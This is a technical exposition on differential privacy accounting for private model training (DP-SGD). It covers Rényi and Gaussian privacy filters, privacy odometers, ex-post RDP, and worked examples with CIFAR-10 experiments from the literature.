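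$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{(\alpha-1)L_T}\big]\le e^{(\alpha-1)B},$$

which is the definition of RDP cost B at order α. Exchanging D and D′ gives the other direction.

The amount of budget used by the end of a run, R_T, is random. Some runs end well below the budget B and others just under it, and the proof uses only the fact that R_T never exceeds B. The developer must therefore report B rather than the amount used. Reporting a smaller figure for a run that ended early requires an odometer.

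Lécuyer proves the same theorem with integrals, which shows how to repair the old proof. In a two-step run, the second cost r₂ varies with the first output, but the filter keeps it at or below the constant B − r₁. This constant can be moved outside the integral, and the first step's factor then cancels the r₁, leaving B.

### An example with a budget of 1.0

Take order 8, a budget of 1.0 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The run is then (ε, δ)-differentially private with

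$$\varepsilon = 1.0+\frac{\ln(10^5)}{7}\approx 2.645 .$$

The sharper conversion from RDP gives about 2.21. It is equally valid here because the filter guarantees ordinary RDP for the whole run, which is all the conversion requires.

The developer starts at q = 0.01 and σ = 1, where each step costs 0.000894. After 800 steps the total is 0.715 and progress has slowed. The remaining 0.285 is enough for any one of these continuations:

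| Settings from step 801 | Cost per step at order 8 | Further steps |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1, q = 0.01 | 0.000894 | 319 |
| σ = 1, q = 0.005 | 0.000189 | 1,511 |
| σ = 2, q = 0.01 | 0.000116 | 2,462 |
| σ = 0.8, q = 0.01 | 0.989 | 0 |

Developers can mix these settings and change them again later, as long as each step passes the check.

Halving the batch and doubling the noise multiplier σ each double the noise in the average gradient, whose standard deviation is σC/(qN). But doubling σ allows over 60% more steps than halving the batch, and each step averages over twice as many examples. The smaller batch needs less computation per step, which may matter more to a developer with limited hardware.

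Noisy metrics draw on the same budget. If the 20 noisy validation counts from the previous section were computed on the same people's data, they would use 0.032 of the budget and leave enough for 283 more steps at σ = 1 or 2,186 at σ = 2.

The zero in the table's last row is correct. At order 8, cutting the noise from 1 to 0.8 multiplies the bound on a step's privacy loss by about 1,100. The increase comes from the last term in the formula for the subsampled Gaussian, which is 0.00014 at σ = 1 and about 1,000 at σ = 0.8. With this little noise, the rare event of being in the batch dominates the bound at order 8. The step is less dangerous than this bound suggests, and a lower order gives a much smaller one, so the choice of order determines which changes of plan fit within the budget.

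### Choosing the order before the run

For the same target of ε = 2.645, the budget at order 6 is 0.342, because the conversion uses up more of ε at a lower order. Starting from nothing spent, the two filters allow:

| Noise multiplier (q = 0.01) | Steps at order 6, budget 0.342 | Steps at order 8, budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 61 | 1 |
| 1 | 586 | 1,119 |
| 2 | 3,965 | 8,638 |

Order 8 is better for a run that stays at σ = 1 or increases the noise. A developer who might reduce the noise near the end needs something closer to order 6, which gives up almost half of the steps at σ = 1. The choice matters less if the run uses more noise than expected. For a run entirely at σ = 2, the order-8 filter allows only about 8% fewer steps than order 10, the best whole-number order. It makes sense to compare orders on a few schedules that the run might follow, including the lowest noise it might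 use. This comparison uses no data, so it uses none of the privacy budget.

In fixed-budget accounting, the developer can pick the best order after the run because the totals are the same for every transcript. Taylor and colleagues state that with a filter, the order must in general be fixed beforehand because the totals depend on the transcript. Suppose a developer ran the order-8 filter, moved to σ = 2 almost at once in response to a noisy metric, and took about 8,600 steps. Order 10 would then give an ε of about 2.54 instead of 2.645. The filter theorem does not support the lower figure, because the developer set no limit at order 10 and the total at that order could have been far higher on other transcripts.

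What if the developer tracks several orders from the start? There are two ways to do it, and they have very different standing.

Feldman and Zrnic's rule is to continue only while every order is within its budget. The rule is valid because each order has its own supermartingale, which is unaffected if the run halts before that order's budget requires it. When the run ends, the guarantee holds at all the tracked orders simultaneously. But adding an order can shorten the run and never lengthen it, so Tran and colleagues describe multi-order filters as more restrictive than a single-order one. With the two budgets in the table, a run at σ = 1 would halt after 586 steps and still report 2.645. The rule is useful when the developer wants a guarantee at many orders, for example to combine the run later with other analyses of the same data.

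Lécuyer proposed a more permissive rule, which lets the run continue while at least one order is within its budget. This would recover the flexibility of fixed-budget accounting without a penalty, but the proof appears to have a gap. It shows that every finished run fits the budget at some order, then applies the single-order theorem at that order. The theorem requires the total to stay within the budget at the same order on every possible transcript, but under this rule the order that fits can differ between transcripts.

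This can happen with ordinary settings. Suppose the developer takes 10 steps at σ = 1 and then, depending on the noisy gradients, takes either 50 steps at σ = 0.8 or another 1,100 at σ = 1. The short branch uses 0.28 of the 0.342 budget at order 6, and the long branch uses 0.99 of the 1.0 budget at order 8, so the generous rule lets both finish. But the long branch uses 0.65 at order 6, and the short branch uses about 49 at order 8. No whole-number order keeps both branches within budget, so the single-order theorem does not cover this run at ε = 2.645. The run may still satisfy (2.645, 10⁻⁵), but the argument offered for that guarantee fails.

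Dividing δ closes the gap. With m orders, set each order's budget using δ/m in place of δ:

$$B(\alpha)=\varepsilon-\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{\alpha-1}.$$

At each order, the probability that a run stays within that order's budget and still has a privacy loss above ε is then at most δ/m. Every finished run is within at least one budget, so the total probability of a loss above ε is at most δ, which implies (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Lécuyer divides δ the same way for the odometer in his paper. This division adds ln(m)/(α−1) to ε. At order 8, the increase is 0.10 for two orders and 0.52 for 38, the number Lécuyer tracks. Most developers would not accept an increase of 0.52 to avoid choosing an order.

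### What adaptivity has cost since 2016

At a single order, a Rényi filter gives as tight a guarantee as fixed-budget Rényi accounting. A developer who sets the order-8 budget at 0.894 and ends up running 1,000 steps at σ = 1 gets the same ε of 2.54 as one who planned those steps. The drawbacks are indirect. The developer must choose the order in advance, may leave some of the budget unused, and gives up exact accounting, which can't simply be used as a stopping rule.

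The first filters were more expensive. Rogers and colleagues proved in 2016 that the simplest rule works, namely adding up the ε and δ values of the steps and halting before either sum passes its limit. For long runs that is far too pessimistic, so they also built a filter whose bound grows at the same rate as advanced composition. For steps with δ = 0, and with S for the sum of the squared ε_i, their filter continues as long as the following expression is at most ε (Taylor and colleagues restate it with its constants):

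$$\sum_i\frac{\varepsilon_i(e^{\varepsilon_i}-1)}{2}+\sqrt{2\Big(S+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{28.04\ln(1/\delta)}\Big)\Big(1+\tfrac12\ln\Big(\frac{28.04\ln(1/\delta)\,S}{\varepsilon^2}+1\Big)\Big)\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

In the earlier example, advanced composition gave a total of 1.57 for 1,000 steps at ε = 0.01 each. With that total as the budget, the extra terms make the 2016 filter halt after 427 steps. Running all 1,000 steps requires a budget of about 2.41.

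Feldman and Zrnic's Rényi filter removed most of this overhead. They built it for a different purpose, giving each training example its own budget. Lécuyer notes that his single-order filter is identical to theirs. A step with ε_i and δ = 0 has an RDP parameter of at most αε_i²/2 at order α, so with a budget of 1.57, their filter allows all 1,000 steps in the example.

To use a step with δ above zero in the Rényi filter, the developer still had to convert its guarantee into a direct bound on the privacy loss, and the general conversion doubles ε. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, avoided that conversion by splitting each step's output distribution into a well-behaved part, with weight 1 − δ_i, and a part with weight δ_i that need not satisfy any condition. Their filter adds up ε_i²/2 for the well-behaved parts and δ_i for the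 rest, and halts before either sum passes its limit. Apart from the δ_i terms, the filter continues while the advanced composition formula, with its original constants, gives at most ε. They conclude that someone who fixes a target in advance can choose everything else adaptively with almost no loss.

This result is sufficient for a database that answers a stream of queries, each with its own ε and δ. It helps less with DP-SGD, because a single (ε, δ) pair describes a subsampled Gaussian step poorly. At q = 0.01, σ = 1 and δ_i = 5 × 10⁻⁹, the smallest ε_i is about 0.92, and by the advanced composition formula 1,000 such steps would need a budget of more than 500. The Rényi filter allows the same steps with a budget of 2.54. Whitehouse and colleagues' proof also covers a version of the Rényi filter that allows each step a small failure probability. That result is more useful for private training,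 because it lets a developer include a component that fails with some tiny probability in the same running total as the gradient steps.

### Full-batch training and the Gaussian filter

Runs that use every example at every step have a simpler option. Gaussian filters add up the squares of the steps' μ values, with μ = 1/σ for each step, and continue while

$$\mu_1^2+\dots+\mu_t^2\le\mu_B^2$$

and guarantee μ_B-GDP for the whole run. Smith and Thakurta proved this in *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022), as did Koskela and colleagues, with exactly the parameters of the non-adaptive theorem.

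For example, a budget of μ_B = 1 corresponds to ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. At a noise multiplier of σ = 20, each full-batch step uses 1/400 of the budget. After 200 steps half is left, and a developer who then doubles σ to 40 can take 800 more steps.

A Gaussian step without subsampling has an RDP loss of α/(2σ²) at order α. With a budget of α/2, the Rényi filter therefore continues while the sum of 1/σ² is at most 1, whatever the value of α. Feldman and Zrnic note that a stopping rule of this kind gives the guarantee at all orders at once, so the developer may pick the best order after the run. The Gaussian filter still certifies a lower ε for the same run because it avoids the lossy conversion from RDP.

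Subsampling removes the Gaussian filter's advantage. The smallest valid μ stays at 1/σ, so the filter counts a step on 1% of the data as if it used the full dataset. A target of ε = 2.645 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a μ_B below 1. At σ = 1, each step has μ = 1, so the Gaussian filter would refuse the first step, while the order-8 Rényi filter allows 1,119 steps.

### Adapting noise and batch size on CIFAR-10

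In 2021, Lécuyer tested whether the adaptivity that a filter allows is useful. The baseline was a ResNet9, a small image classifier, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with σ = 1, batches of 512 images, a clipping norm of 1 and a fixed learning rate. The adaptive runs had the same total privacy budget and started from the same settings.

Every 10 epochs, the adaptive policy counted the correctly classified training images and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100. Each count adds 0.0004 to the privacy loss at order 8, less than half of what a training step adds at q = 0.01 and σ = 1, and the filter included it in the total. If the count had risen by at least three standard deviations, the policy reduced the privacy loss per step for the next 10 epochs. Otherwise, it increased the privacy loss per step, but never above the baseline. One version of the policy changed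 σ in steps of 0.1, and another changed the batch size in steps of 128 images, with a minimum of 256. Neither reduced the privacy loss per step further unless the remaining budget would last for more than 50 epochs at the current rate.

To use less of the privacy budget, the method adds more noise while the model is learning easily, then reduces it when learning stalls. In the experiments, the noise rose early and fell as accuracy levelled off. The adaptive runs lasted up to three times as many epochs as the non-adaptive ones.

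| Policy | Mean test accuracy | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | 54.58% | 53.40–55.24% |
| Adaptive batch size | 55.56% | 54.93–56.38% |
| Adaptive noise | 57.22% | 56.96–57.40% |

Adapting the noise gained 2.64 percentage points on average, and its worst run beat the best baseline run by more than 1.7 points. Adapting the batch size gained about one point, and its range of results overlaps with the baseline's. This ordering is consistent with the earlier example, in which adding noise allowed more steps than reducing the batch size did. The longest adaptive runs took 15 hours, compared with 3.5 for the baseline.

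The gain may be overstated. Lécuyer tracked 38 Rényi orders in his experiments. If the filter used his generous rule, fully proving the privacy guarantee would require dividing δ among those orders, which adds about 0.5 to ε at order 8 and 0.9 at order 5. The baseline needs no correction, so the adaptive runs would have had to be somewhat shorter to match its proved ε.

The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from adapting. The adaptive runs trained for longer with more noise, and a developer could plan that in advance, for instance by using σ = 1.5 throughout and as many epochs as the budget allows. Such a schedule would need no filter or noisy counts, and it could use an exact accountant. Lécuyer compared the adaptive policies with one fixed setting, and said the aim was to show the promise of adaptive budgets in controlled experiments, not to build the best private model.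 Including a longer, noisier fixed schedule among the baselines would help a developer judge whether a filter is worthwhile on a new task.

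## Claiming a smaller privacy loss after stopping early

A developer who runs the order-8 filter with a budget of 1.0 and stops after 100 steps at σ = 1 still has to report ε = 2.645, although the run used only 0.089 of the budget.

A developer can claim a smaller privacy loss by planning fewer steps or setting a lower budget before the run, but training must then stop at that limit. Without a limit set in advance, the developer needs an odometer to claim the smaller loss. The odometer's figure describes the finished run rather than the training procedure, so it means something different from an (ε, δ) guarantee.

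### What an odometer promises

Let L_t be the privacy loss of the transcript after t steps, and let U_t be the odometer's reading, a number computed from the privacy parameters of those steps. The odometer is valid at failure probability δ if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every strategy for choosing the steps,

$$\Pr_{D}\big[\,L_t > U_t \text{ for some } t\,\big]\le\delta .$$

Whitehouse and colleagues write the definition this way. The original definition by Rogers and colleagues bounds the loss only at the end of the interaction, but it is equivalent because the bound must hold for every attacker strategy. If the probability that some reading was too low exceeded δ, an attacker could stop the first time this happened, and the bound at the end would fail too often.

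The developer can therefore stop at any time, for any reason found in the transcript, and quote the current reading.

An (ε, δ) guarantee is a property of the training procedure, and its ε is known before anyone uses the data. An odometer reading is an output of the run and depends on the data through the transcript. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (Räisä, Koskela and Honkela, 2026) illustrates the difference with an extreme case, an algorithm that publishes the whole dataset with probability one half and otherwise publishes nothing. A valid odometer can read zero when the algorithm publishes nothing and infinity when it publishes the data. Both readings are correct, yet the algorithm has no finite ε at any δ below one half.

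For this reason they reject the sentence in Lécuyer's odometer theorem that says the whole interaction is (ε, δ)-differentially private at the final reading. His proof supports only the theorem's bound on the privacy loss.

The failure probability also applies to all runs together. Suppose only one run in 1,000 stops by step 100. With δ = 10⁻⁵, all of an odometer's failures could occur in those runs, and then one in 100 of them would have a loss above the reading. A developer who expects very early stops to be rare should pick a smaller δ.

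### Why the plug-in claim can fail

An ordinary accountant can be applied to the realised steps and noise levels only if its composition rule remains valid when the run can stop early. Rogers and colleagues proved that the simplest rule, which adds up the ε values, remains valid because a step with δ = 0 never has a loss above its ε. Rules such as advanced composition do not, because they rely on positive and negative losses cancelling. They give a level that the loss rarely exceeds after a number of steps fixed in advance. If the run can end at any time, the loss may exceed that level more often, because the run can end just when the losses have failed to cancel.

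Full-batch Gaussian steps show how large the error can be. After t steps the privacy loss is normally distributed, so it is easy to compute the level it exceeds with probability δ = 10⁻⁵. Suppose an attacker who knows both candidate datasets controls the stopping and ends the run the first time the loss exceeds the level for that t. The attacker succeeds within 1,000 steps with probability about 4 in 10,000, roughly 40 times δ, whatever the noise multiplier. With no limit on the number of steps, success is certain, because a random walk eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of its standard deviation. Rényi accounting gives a somewhat looser bound, but if the accountant uses the best order for each t, the attacker still succeeds with probability nearly four times the stated δ.

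In practice, developers watch metrics rather than the privacy loss, but the two can be correlated. If a few unusual records largely determine a noisy validation count, the run may tend to stop soon after the model has learned one of them, when that person's privacy loss is high. An accountant that receives only q, σ and the number of steps cannot rule this out.

### An odometer at one Rényi order

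The filter proof used M_t = exp((α−1)(L_t − R_t)), where R_t is the sum of the RDP parameters at order α over the steps so far. M_t starts at 1 and never grows on average. The filter proof needed only its average at the halting time, but an odometer needs a bound on M_t that holds over the whole run. Ville's inequality provides this bound, since a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1, such as M_t, has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ.

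In gambling terms, if a player starts with $1, cannot go into debt and has no favourable bets, their chance of ever holding $100 is at most 1%. If the chance were higher, playing until they reached $100 would make a profit on average.

Applied to M_t, the inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all t at once,

$$L_t < R_t+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the odometer's reading. To run the odometer, the developer fixes α and δ in advance and keeps the same running total as for the filter, but does not check it against a budget.

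The odometer reading is Mironov's standard conversion from RDP to ε, so the plug-in figure at a given order is a valid reading if the developer fixed that order before the run. It may not be valid if the developer chose the order afterwards.

With q = 0.01, σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and order 8 again, the odometer reads 1.645 before the first step, and no run can produce a lower figure at this order. It reads 1.73 after 100 steps and 2.18 after 600. If the developer takes 800 steps at σ = 1 and then 500 at σ = 2, the two stages add 0.715 + 0.058 = 0.773 to the initial reading, which brings it to 2.42.

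The developer can use a filter and an odometer on the same run. If both use the same order, they are based on the same M_t, so one δ covers both. That last run could have the guarantee (2.645, 10⁻⁵), fixed beforehand, and an odometer reading of 2.42.

### Tracking more than one order

After 100 steps, order 9 would give 1.62 instead of 1.73. A developer who tracks both orders and reports the lower figure relies on both bounds, and the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 2δ.

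Dividing δ among the orders solves the problem, as it does for the filter. With orders 8 and 9, the lower reading after 100 steps is then 1.70. After 600 steps it is 2.28, which is worse than the 2.18 from order 8 alone.

Averaging wastes less. Give each order a weight w_α before the run, with the weights adding up to 1. A weighted average of supermartingales is again a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality applies to the average as a whole:

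$$\sum_\alpha w_\alpha\,e^{(\alpha-1)(L_t-R_t^{(\alpha)})}<\frac1\delta\quad\text{for all }t.$$

The reading is the L_t that makes the two sides equal. With equal weights on orders 8 and 9, it is 1.66 after 100 steps and 2.27 after 600. It is never higher than the reading from dividing δ in the same proportions, because each term is smaller than the sum.

A single order is usually good enough for this run, and the developer can choose it with only a rough idea of when the run might end. Among whole-number orders at σ = 1, order 8 gives the lowest reading for any stop between about 230 and 1,500 steps, and order 9 is better for nearly all earlier stops.

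### The four claims on the same runs

The table compares the claims for three runs at q = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The fixed-budget plan is 1,000 steps for the first two runs, and 1,300 steps with σ never below 1 for the third. The filter has order 8 and a budget of 1.0. Figures in brackets use the sharper conversion from RDP.

| Claim | 100 steps, σ = 1 | 600 steps, σ = 1 | 800 at σ = 1, then 500 at σ = 2 | Status |
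|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 2.54 (2.11) | 2.54 (2.11) | 2.81 (2.37) | (ε, δ) guarantee |
| Filter | 2.645 (2.21) | 2.645 (2.21) | 2.645 (2.21) | (ε, δ) guarantee |
| Plug-in, best order afterwards | 1.62 | 2.18 | 2.42 | Not proved |
| Odometer, order 8 | 1.73 | 2.18 | 2.42 | Bound on the realised loss |
| Odometer, orders 8 and 9 averaged | 1.66 | 2.27 | 2.51 | Bound on the realised loss |

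The plug-in and order-8 odometer figures agree for the two longer runs because order 8 happens to be the best order for them. The developer may quote this figure only if they chose order 8 before training started.

The sharper conversion gives an (ε, δ) guarantee but doesn't bound the privacy loss itself, so the odometer cannot use it. Räisä and colleagues leave open whether any form of this conversion holds for claims made after the run. With the sharper conversion, the 1,000-step plan has a guarantee of 2.11 whether or not the run stops early. That is both lower than the odometer's reading at step 600 and a stronger kind of claim. In this example, the odometer helps only if training stops before about step 520.

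### What any odometer has to give up

A filter can match fixed-parameter composition, but Rogers and colleagues proved in 2016 that an odometer can't. For steps with δ = 0 on a dataset of n people, no valid odometer has a reading of the form

$$\sum_i\varepsilon_i\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon_i}-1}{e^{\varepsilon_i}+1}+o\!\left(\sqrt{\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2\,\ln\frac{\ln n}{\delta}}\right),$$

where o(·) stands for a term that grows strictly more slowly than the expression in brackets. Advanced composition has ln(1/δ) where this formula has ln(ln n/δ). Ignoring constants, an odometer that works at every scale must therefore be larger by a factor of

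$$\sqrt{1+\frac{\ln\ln n}{\ln(1/\delta)}}.$$

The proof uses an attacker whose only adaptive choice is when to stop. In each of n rounds, the attacker asks for a noisy yes-or-no answer with ε = 1/n, which moves the privacy loss up or down by ε. The loss is a random walk with a slight upward drift. The attacker stops at the first round t where the loss exceeds its drift by a constant times ε√(t ln(ln n/δ)).

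To show that this happens often enough, the proof uses only the walk's positions at times m, m², m³ and so on, up to n. There are about ln n such times if m is treated as a constant. The walk grows so much longer between one time and the next that its earlier position hardly matters, so these times give the attacker nearly independent chances. Each chance succeeds with a probability of about δ/ln n, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about δ. An odometer with lower readings would fail too often against this attacker.

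The argument does not apply to a filter, which guarantees only that the privacy loss stays within the full budget. The developer reports that budget even if the attacker chooses to stop when most of it is unused.

At δ = 10⁻⁵ the factor is 1.08 for n = 1,000 and 1.11 for n = 1,000,000. The proof also uses n as the number of rounds, so these values apply equally to runs of n steps. Rogers and colleagues note that the gap disappears when δ is much smaller than 1/n, which is how δ should be set. In practice, the constants in a construction and the choice of where to tune it matter far more.

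### Three generations of odometers

Rogers and colleagues built their own odometer from a concentration bound with a tuning parameter. The bound is tight only when the total of the ε_i² is near the value chosen for that parameter, so they used a series of values, doubling from 1/n² to 1, where n is the number of people in the dataset, and divided δ among them. The odometer's reading therefore depends on n, and it loosens quickly once the total passes 1.

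Lécuyer applied the same idea to Rényi accounting in 2021. His odometer consists of nested Rényi filters, each with twice the budget of the one before. Filter f has a failure probability of δ/(2f²), and these probabilities add up to less than δ. The reading is the smallest budget the run has not yet exceeded, plus ln(2f²/δ)/(α−1). At order 8 alone, the first budget is 1.74 and the reading is 3.49 for all three runs in the table above. The nested budgets turn out to be unnecessary, and Ville's inequality gives readings of 1.73 to 2.42 for the same runs.

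His odometer does bound the loss at all times, because his theorem allows every strategy, including stopping the first time the bound fails. Whitehouse and colleagues state that it does not, but Räisä and colleagues accept it as an odometer in the 2016 sense.

The 2023 paper by Whitehouse and colleagues has three odometers, all functions of V, the sum of the ε_i².

- The filter odometer is a straight line in V that touches the advanced composition curve at one total V*, chosen in advance. For steps with δ = 0 it is exactly the single-order Rényi odometer, with α = 1 + √(2 ln(1/δ)/V*).
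- The mixture odometer averages over a continuous range of such lines, as the weighted sum above does for two orders.
- The stitched odometer joins separate bounds for successive ranges of V. For large V it grows like √(V ln ln V), the slowest rate of the three.

The next table gives their readings for steps with ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The filter and mixture odometers are tuned for 1,000 steps, the stitched odometer starts at 100 steps, and the 2016 odometer assumes 50,000 people.

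| Method | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced composition, length fixed in advance | 0.48 | 1.57 | 5.30 |
| Rogers and colleagues | 0.99 | 3.16 | 10.35 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues, filter | 0.84 | 1.57 | 8.85 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues, mixture | 0.59 | 1.70 | 5.85 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues, stitched | 0.52 | 1.80 | 6.17 |

The 2016 odometer's readings are about twice the fixed-length figures throughout. (Whitehouse and colleagues restate that odometer with different constants, which would give 2.64 at 1,000 steps.) The mixture odometer stays within about 20% of the fixed-length figures across a hundredfold range of run lengths. Its inventors conjecture that their bounds essentially can't be improved in general, since lower readings early in the run require higher ones later.

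None of the odometers in this table suits DP-SGD because, like the (ε, δ) filters, they need an ε for every step. A developer training with DP-SGD should use one Rényi order or a weighted average of a few orders.

### Fine-tuning with an odometer

Odometers are well suited to fine-tuning because the model usually performs well after a small but unknown number of epochs. Lécuyer took a ResNet18 image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 and batches of 512, planning to run for 50 epochs.

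| Stopping point | Epochs | ε |
|---|---|---|
| End of the plan, fixed-budget accounting | 50 | 5.76 |
| Preferred model, odometer | 20 | 4.7 |
| 80% accuracy, fixed noise, odometer | 6 | 3.24 |
| 80% accuracy, adaptive noise, odometer | under 8 | 1.45 |

In the last row, training began at σ = 2. The policy lowered σ by 0.1 after every epoch in which a noisy count of correctly classified training images had not clearly risen.

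Stopping at epoch 20 instead of running all 50 reduces the privacy loss by about 18%. The much larger drop from 3.24 to 1.45 comes from the extra noise, since both figures are odometer readings. A developer could also have planned eight epochs at σ = 2 and reported an ordinary guarantee, but Lécuyer did not test this alternative. The odometer removes the need to guess the number of epochs in advance.

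He also took the stopping points from accuracy curves over five runs rather than from a private stopping rule. A developer without public test images would have to use some of the privacy budget to learn that accuracy had reached 80%.

### Claims that survive post-processing

An odometer bounds the privacy loss of the full transcript, but most developers release only the final weights. An (ε, δ) guarantee for the transcript also holds for the weights, because discarding part of an output never weakens such a guarantee. An odometer instead guarantees that the loss exceeds the claimed ε with probability at most δ, and Räisä and colleagues proved that this kind of guarantee can fail when part of the output is discarded.

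Suppose an algorithm has three possible outputs and claims ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Output | Probability under D | Probability under D′ | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00001 | 0 | infinite |
| B | 0.5 | 0.18394 | 1 |
| C | 0.49999 | 0.81606 | −0.49 |

The loss exceeds 1 only for output A, so the claim holds. If someone then relabels A and B as the same output, the combined output has a loss of 1.00002 and occurs half the time, so the loss exceeds the claimed value with probability one half. The excess is far too small to hurt anyone, but a definition is a poor basis for claims about a released model if relabelling outputs can make a true claim false.

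Their replacement is ex-post RDP, which Ghazi and colleagues proposed independently in a 2025 paper on hyperparameter tuning. The algorithm outputs a result together with a claimed cost r, which may depend on the data. At order α, every pair of neighbouring datasets must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[e^{(\alpha-1)(L-r)}\big]\le 1,$$

where L is the privacy loss from seeing both the result and r. If r is a constant, this is ordinary RDP. The left-hand side is also the average of M_t at the stopping time, with the accumulated cost as r, so an adaptive run that stops whenever the developer likes satisfies the definition. The proof assumes some maximum number of steps, but that number can be arbitrarily large at no cost.

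Räisä and colleagues proved that ex-post RDP still holds after any post-processing, as long as the original r is kept with the result. The claimed privacy losses of successive analyses at the same order add up. If r can never exceed a limit B, the algorithm satisfies ordinary RDP with privacy loss bound B, which is the filter theorem.

So the developer who stops after 100 steps can release the weights with an ex-post RDP loss of 0.089 at order 8. Ghazi and colleagues' conversion adds the same ln(1/δ)/(α−1) to this, giving an ε of 1.73. Nobody has yet determined whether the converted claim still holds after post-processing, so the order and the RDP loss should appear next to the ε.

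### Stopping on private validation data

Ex-post RDP also covers a developer who stops when accuracy on private held-out data is high enough. Earlier methods of this kind could check accuracy only on the training data. The theorem by Räisä and colleagues needs a split into training and validation people that does not depend on the data, and a stopping test whose total RDP cost, over all the checks it might make, is at most r_val. If the training steps up to the stop cost r₁, …, r_t, the developer may claim

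$$\max(r_1+\dots+r_t,\; r_{\text{val}}).$$

The maximum replaces the sum because, as in the fixed-length case, each person is in only one of the two sets.

In the running example, 20 validation counts, each with noise of standard deviation 50, have a total privacy loss of 0.032 at order 8. The privacy loss from 100 training steps is larger, at 0.089, so the reading stays at 1.73. The counts affect the reading only if the run stops within its first 35 steps.

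Räisä and colleagues tested this on the last layer of a vision transformer, a large image model, using 50 CIFAR-10 images per class for training and another 50 for validation. Training first ran for enough steps to reach ε = 1.5 at δ = 1/500, then continued until validation accuracy passed a threshold. When the validation data was private, they allowed five accuracy checks, each with added noise. Some accepted models had validation accuracy below the threshold, but final test accuracies were similar to those from runs with public validation data. The reported ε does not include the privacy loss from tuning the hyperparameters.

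Their accounting converts the privacy loss at many orders to ε and reports the smallest ε, on the grounds that each one is valid. This appears to have the same gap as choosing order 9 after seeing where the run stopped, because each order's ε has its own failure probability of δ and the best order can differ between stopping points. Dividing δ among the orders in use would close the gap. With at most ten stopping points, at most ten orders are in use, so ε would rise by no more than ln(10)/(α−1).

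A second experiment compared two private accuracy tests. The task was to generate synthetic census records and stop once a classifier trained on them reached 82.5% accuracy on real validation data. The noise in the released statistics fell in up to seven stages. The noise at each stage was correlated with the earlier noise so that the latest release contained all the information in the previous ones, and only its privacy loss counted. About 60% of the results accepted using noisy accuracies were truly above the threshold, compared with about 40% for the sparse vector technique, although the sparse vector runs stopped earlier and had a lower ε. This fits the earlier calculation, in which AboveThreshold was more likely to stop a run too soon.

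### How much an odometer may look at

The odometers described so far compute their readings from the settings of each step and ignore the outputs. In *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026) asked how much is lost by doing so. They distinguish three levels of information: the rules of the interaction, fixed in advance; the mechanisms the run ends up using; and the outputs. The odometers of Rogers and colleagues and Whitehouse and colleagues use the mechanisms but not the outputs.

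They measure an odometer's precision by its overshoot, the largest amount by which the reading exceeds the true loss during the run, on average and in the worst case over datasets and strategies. They then construct two processes in which extra information keeps the overshoot bounded when it would otherwise grow without limit. In the first, the loss in round i is either zero or of size i, depending on which mechanism is selected. An odometer that uses the selected mechanisms has a bounded overshoot, while the overshoot of any odometer that uses only the selection rules grows at least as fast as t^(3/2). In the second, the loss is a random walk whose position is revealed by the outputs. An odometer that uses the outputs has an overshoot of at most 2, while the overshoot of one that uses only the mechanisms grows at least as fast as √t.

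Filters show similar gaps. In one example, each round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a mechanism that reveals the whole database. With δ = 10⁻⁹, a filter that checks each mechanism before it runs can allow at least 631 releases on average, compared with about one for a filter whose stopping time does not depend on the mechanisms. These averages leave out the longest runs, up to a total probability of δ, because approximate differential privacy puts no limit on them. Using the outputs as well can help a filter by a similar amount, and so can using its own randomness.

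The first comparison supports the existing practice of Rényi filters and odometers, which count the privacy loss only for the steps actually taken. Using the outputs to claim a smaller loss may be harder in DP-SGD. In the constructed example, the size of the loss can be seen from the outputs, but a noisy gradient does not show how much it reveals about a particular person unless that person's own gradient is known. A single loss figure based on the outputs must also hold for every person who might have been in the data.

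## What changes when batches are subsampled

Subsampling makes two earlier results hard to apply to DP-SGD. The proof that an odometer must report a higher privacy loss than fixed-length accounting uses noisy yes-or-no answers, which behave differently from noisy gradients. The Gaussian filter matches exact fixed-budget accounting only for full batches.

Odometers still carry a penalty in DP-SGD, although it is small for runs of realistic length. An exact accountant does not work as a filter, because a run can pass every check and yet exceed its budget.

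### The odometer's penalty in DP-SGD

In the proof by Rogers and colleagues, every answer moves the privacy loss up or down by exactly 1/n. To compare this with a DP-SGD step, take a person whose clipped gradient always has length C and points in the same direction, and suppose that everyone else's gradients are zero. Let y be the noisy sum along that direction in units of C. If D includes the person and D′ does not, the privacy loss of the step is

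$$\ell(y)=\ln\!\Big(1-q+q\,e^{(2y-1)/(2\sigma^2)}\Big).$$

This loss can't fall below ln(1−q), which is about −0.01 at q = 0.01, but it has no upper limit. The 2016 proof therefore fails in two places. Its theorem covers odometers that receive an ε for each step with δ = 0, and no finite ε exists here. Its central lemma, which shows that a random walk moves far from its mean often enough, assumes steps of bounded size.

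An attacker could still extract a noisy bit from the step by recording only whether y exceeds a cutoff. At q = 0.01 and σ = 1, a cutoff just above zero gives the kind of answer the proof needs, with an ε of about 0.007. But DP-SGD uses the whole noisy gradient, so the transcript contains y itself. The privacy loss is then ℓ(y), not the loss of the bit, so the 2016 construction doesn't describe a real training run.

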